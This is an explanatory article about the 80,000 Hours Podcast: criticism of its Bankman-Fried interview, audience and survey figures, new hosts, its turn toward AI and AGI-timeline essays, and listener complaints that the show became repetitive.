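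Other critics said that the interview had made Bankman-Fried seem more frugal than he was. Wiblin had introduced him as a billionaire who slept on a beanbag and lived with roommates, and one critic thought Wiblin had most likely meant to mislead the audience. Wiblin denied this. He said he had believed press profiles, including a video of Bankman-Fried with a Toyota Corolla, and Bankman-Fried had not contradicted him. As far as Wiblin could remember, nobody else corrected him after the episode came out. There is no evidence that he knew the description was misleading, but the mistake exposes a weakness in the method, because guests check the transcript for things they regret saying and have little reason to correct a flattering error.

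Other interviewers admired Bankman-Fried too. The economist Tyler Cowen, who has been a guest on Wiblin's show, interviewed him that March for Conversations with Tyler. The episode, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, introduced him as "a leading practitioner of effective altruism". Professional investors also missed the fraud, so harder questions from Wiblin would probably not have uncovered it. But such questions could have shown listeners how little they knew about the company behind the donations.

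## The podcast's audience, its influence and the turn to AI

The podcast kept growing after the Bankman-Fried interview, though more slowly. In October 2023 Wiblin forecast on the EA Forum that people would spend about 300,000 hours on it that year, 15–20% more than in 2022. 80,000 Hours later put the total at 306,205, but its table shows growth of 11%, after 40% the year before. The two counts probably differ in scope, since Wiblin described adding up statistics from Apple, Spotify and Google, while the table covers all the show's feeds.

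| Year | Interviews | Hours of listening and viewing | Subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 128,881 | 32,369 |
| 2021 | 29 | 195,902 | 41,190 |
| 2022 | 33 | 275,194 | 60,738 |
| 2023 | 31 | 306,205 | 78,445 |
| 2024 | 45 | 374,880 | 99,416 |

The listening hours are estimates. The subscriber count combines Apple Podcasts, Spotify and YouTube, so it probably includes anyone who follows the show on two of them twice. In 2024 subscribers averaged less than four hours of listening each, which is less than two typical episodes, so many of them must hardly listen at all.

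80,000 Hours attributes the growth in 2024 to video. YouTube supplied 20% of that year's listening and viewing hours, or about 75,000. The other 300,000 or so were slightly fewer than the total for 2023, so the audio audience had stopped growing even though the show released 14 more interviews. By June 2025 YouTube's share was 64%, and total listening and viewing had reached an annual rate of 560,000 hours.

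Michelle Hutchinson (2025), in *Changes to the 80k podcast*, reported about 127,000 subscribers across the three platforms that November. Figures for 2026 are less complete. OutlierKit's *80,000 Hours YouTube channel analysis*, an automated estimate from around September, gives 82,400 subscribers on YouTube alone. The channel had roughly 50,000 at most in the summer of 2025, so it was still growing quickly, but it also carries videos that are not podcast episodes.

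### Who credits the podcast

Hutchinson's main evidence that the show affects careers came from a 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Respondents were asked what had interested them in working on global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics and dangerous AI. Among those who said 80,000 Hours had influenced them significantly, 45% said the podcast was an important part of that influence. They could name several of the organisation's programmes, and they named the podcast most often. Hutchinson did not give the number of people behind the percentage.

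The 2024 effective altruism survey had 2,078 respondents. 80,000 Hours reported that 59% of those who answered the question said it had been important in getting them involved in the movement, and 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good. These figures cover the podcast, website, job board and career advice together. About 15% of men and 10% of women named the podcast itself among those largest influences, which Hutchinson said made it about as influential as the movement's conferences.

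Both surveys mostly reached people who had stayed interested, since someone who disliked an episode and never thought about effective altruism again would be unlikely to answer. Also, 18.5% of respondents to the effective altruism survey had reached it through 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowered the share who called 80,000 Hours important in getting them involved from 59% to 53%.

Self-reports also cannot show what listeners would have done without the podcast. A biologist who moves into pandemic prevention after hearing ten episodes may sincerely credit the podcast, but a friend might have suggested the same move a month later. The surveys could also miss some of the show's influence, because other listeners may have forgotten where they first heard an idea. Measuring the show's effect would require comparing listeners with similar people who never heard it.

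People answered both surveys before 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus in 2025. Hutchinson used the results to argue for expanding the podcast, but they were about a show that covered a much wider range of subjects than the one she was planning.

### New hosts and a new manager

Luisa Rodriguez was the first person to join Wiblin as a regular host. She had been MacAskill's chief of staff and had helped research his book *What We Owe the Future*. Wiblin still hosted most episodes, managed the team and decided its strategy.

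He also led the selection of a new board when 80,000 Hours left its parent charity, Effective Ventures. 80,000 Hours announced the separation in December 2023 and completed it on 1 April 2025. It became two British organisations with separate boards, one to run its programmes and the other to handle donations and own its intellectual property. It expected the change to give it more legal, financial and reputational independence.

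In 2025 Hutchinson, who had been running the one-on-one advising team, took over the podcast's strategy so that Wiblin could concentrate on hosting. She wrote that he had "historically felt the need to rush to get episodes out" and would benefit from spending much more time on research and editing. This is surprising, because he and Harris described thorough preparation. Hutchinson planned to hire people to look for guests, draft questions, edit recordings and write titles, because the hosts were still doing most of this work themselves.

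The team grew quickly. In March, 80,000 Hours reported in its *Half-year update* (2026) that it had hired two more hosts and that the podcast would soon have ten staff. In June, one new host, Qureshi (2026), wrote in *Introducing myself as a new host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast* that she had studied maths and philosophy at Oxford and worked for three years in the water industry, mostly on desalination. She then spent a year researching when AI might transform the world, before joining 80,000 Hours as a writer.

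By August the podcast team had become the "studio team", with four hosts, according to *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* (De Santis, 2026). The show's website profiles only three of them: Wiblin, Rodriguez and Zershaaneh Qureshi. Wiblin was still hosting late in the year, and his 80,000 Hours author page lists podcast work up to November 2026.

### Why most episodes are about AI

Hutchinson expected around 80% of episodes to be about AI for the foreseeable future, which was a large change. As of July 2026, 80,000 Hours had filed 90 of the 277 episodes in its archive (about a third) under AI, although some episodes under other headings also cover it.

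The podcast was following the rest of the organisation in turning to AI. Early in 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to put its proactive effort into helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can. It considered this the most pressing problem in the world.

Wiblin's main argument for AI in 2017 was that it was neglected, but Hutchinson's case for the podcast relied more on timing. AI was becoming a public issue, and powerful people had to make decisions about it without a background in the technology. 80,000 Hours had studied it for a decade and could help them. She wanted the show to influence what listeners did in their current jobs as well as which jobs they took.

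This changed the intended audience. Hutchinson said the team was less focused on university students, because they would take longer to reach jobs where they could help. 80,000 Hours' *Producer* (2026), a job advert from August, lists staff at leading AI companies and people working on AI policy among the show's main target audiences. A student has plenty of time to become an official or a researcher if AGI is 20 years away, but the people already in those jobs matter much more if it is three years away.

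### The essay on AGI forecasts

On 10 February 2026, the show released a 25-minute spoken essay by Wiblin, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026). He set out to explain why many experts had brought their forecasts of AGI's arrival forward early in 2025 and then pushed them back again.

The early excitement came from OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies trained such models by having them attempt huge numbers of maths and coding problems and rewarding correct answers. Many people hoped these skills would carry over to tasks that are harder to check, such as organising an event, but during 2025 it became clear that they mostly weren't doing so.

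The other disappointment was how much computing power reasoning models needed. Drawing on the work of Toby Ord, the co-founder of Giving What We Can, Wiblin said that more than two-thirds of the models' improvement seemed to come from giving them longer to think. Companies could increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to increase it to 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary questions. The training was inefficient too, because a model might write hundreds of pages and learn only whether its final answer was right. Forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date for AGI from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year.

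Wiblin's own forecast was about a narrower milestone, AI systems that can do all the work of AI research and development. He would be "pretty shocked" to see this in 2027, but found 2028 imaginable and 2029 or 2030 plausible. He strongly disagreed that progress had stopped, and pointed out that the annualised revenue of three leading AI companies had risen almost fivefold in a year to $30 billion, when even optimistic forecasters had expected $16 billion. He added that well-known sceptics now expected AGI in about ten years, which he thought was still too little time to prepare comfortably.

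The essay was outdated within weeks. In an August follow-up, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) said it might be the "worst-timed thing I've ever published". While he was finishing the original essay, programmers were discovering that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete substantial projects with little supervision.

He also withdrew much of the argument about cost. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that using models still cost only about 3% as much as paying a person, even as the models took on longer tasks. The models were thinking for longer mainly because they were doing bigger jobs, which would take a person longer too.

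Wiblin brought his forecast forward by about a year. He could now imagine AI research being fully automated in 2027 and thought it plausible in 2028. He still saw a real chance of a slower path lasting into the mid-2030s, partly because AI remained poor at open-ended work. One of his examples was an AI-managed café in Stockholm, whose bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

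In the first essay, Wiblin said he was not very confident in his explanation, and he gave a good reason: whenever one way of improving AI ran out, companies had found another.

### Complaints about repetition

Hutchinson's announcement in November 2025 drew complaints from longtime listeners. Matt Lerner wrote that he listened less than before and had largely stopped sharing episodes with people outside effective altruism. He argued that someone who would never start with three hours on AI might have enjoyed three hours on vaccines, subscribed, and learned about AI later. Forum users gave his comment a score of 108, compared with 79 for the announcement itself.

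Others agreed. One had recommended the podcast to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since it switched to AI. Another worked in AI and was interested in safety, but found the AI episodes repetitive. These were a handful of committed fans on the movement's own forum, so they may not be typical of the audience. But they were describing a loss of word-of-mouth recommendations, which had been one way the show reached new people.

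Wiblin replied that he had already started to worry that the show was too narrow and repetitive. But he warned forum readers that it would probably never interest them as much as it once had, because its strategy had changed.

Lerner answered that the show had become less interesting to everyone. He thought the show could do the most good by reaching powerful people who were not AI specialists or had not made up their minds, but these were the people least likely to start listening.

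Wiblin gave two reasons why a less interesting show might still do more good. The first is that a specialist podcast can be very influential if it gives a few people information they need. The second is that YouTube works differently from audio apps, so an interview that makes familiar points very well may bore regular subscribers but still persuade a stranger who sees it recommended there. Hutchinson added that YouTube viewers rarely find new episodes through a subscription, so frequent releases seem less likely to put them off.

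YouTube now accounts for most of the time people spend on the show, which supports part of this. But the viewing figures do not show who the viewers are or whether they do anything differently afterwards. 80,000 Hours has said its YouTube viewers may be less engaged than its other listeners, and Hutchinson accepted that they might be a much worse audience. Wiblin's two reasons also favour different episodes, because people at AI companies and in AI policy do not need the introductory material that might persuade a newcomer on YouTube.

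Wiblin eventually agreed with most of Lerner's criticism. He said the show had "swung too far away from what people like" and that he needed more unexpected guests and a wider range of topics. Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, had suggested inviting prominent researchers who doubt that today's language models will lead to AGI, such as Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton. Bouchard argued that even a host who was 95% sure these researchers were wrong would learn to make a better case by answering them. Hutchinson hoped to try debates, which Wiblin had previously avoided.

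The show's range of topics does not seem to have widened much in 2026. In February it released interviews about AI safety with Max Harms and Ajeya Cotra, as well as Wiblin's essay. The only other episode that month in 80,000 Hours' listing was a repeat of an interview about depression and anxiety. In April the show released a compilation in which 17 experts discussed subjects including pesticide bans and gene drives. Of six episodes from May to mid-June on TuneIn, an audio service, four were about AI and two were career advice from Benjamin Todd.

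The previous year also had exceptions. 80,000 Hours' *2025 Highlight-o-thon* (2025) includes Ian Dunt on how Britain is governed and Hugh White on what he would say to Americans. The AI episodes had more variety of opinion in 2026. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most famous scientists, argued that he knew how to build safe superintelligence, and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind explained where he disagreed with "doomers". But both were already working on AI safety, and by July the show's archive listed neither LeCun nor Sutton as a guest.
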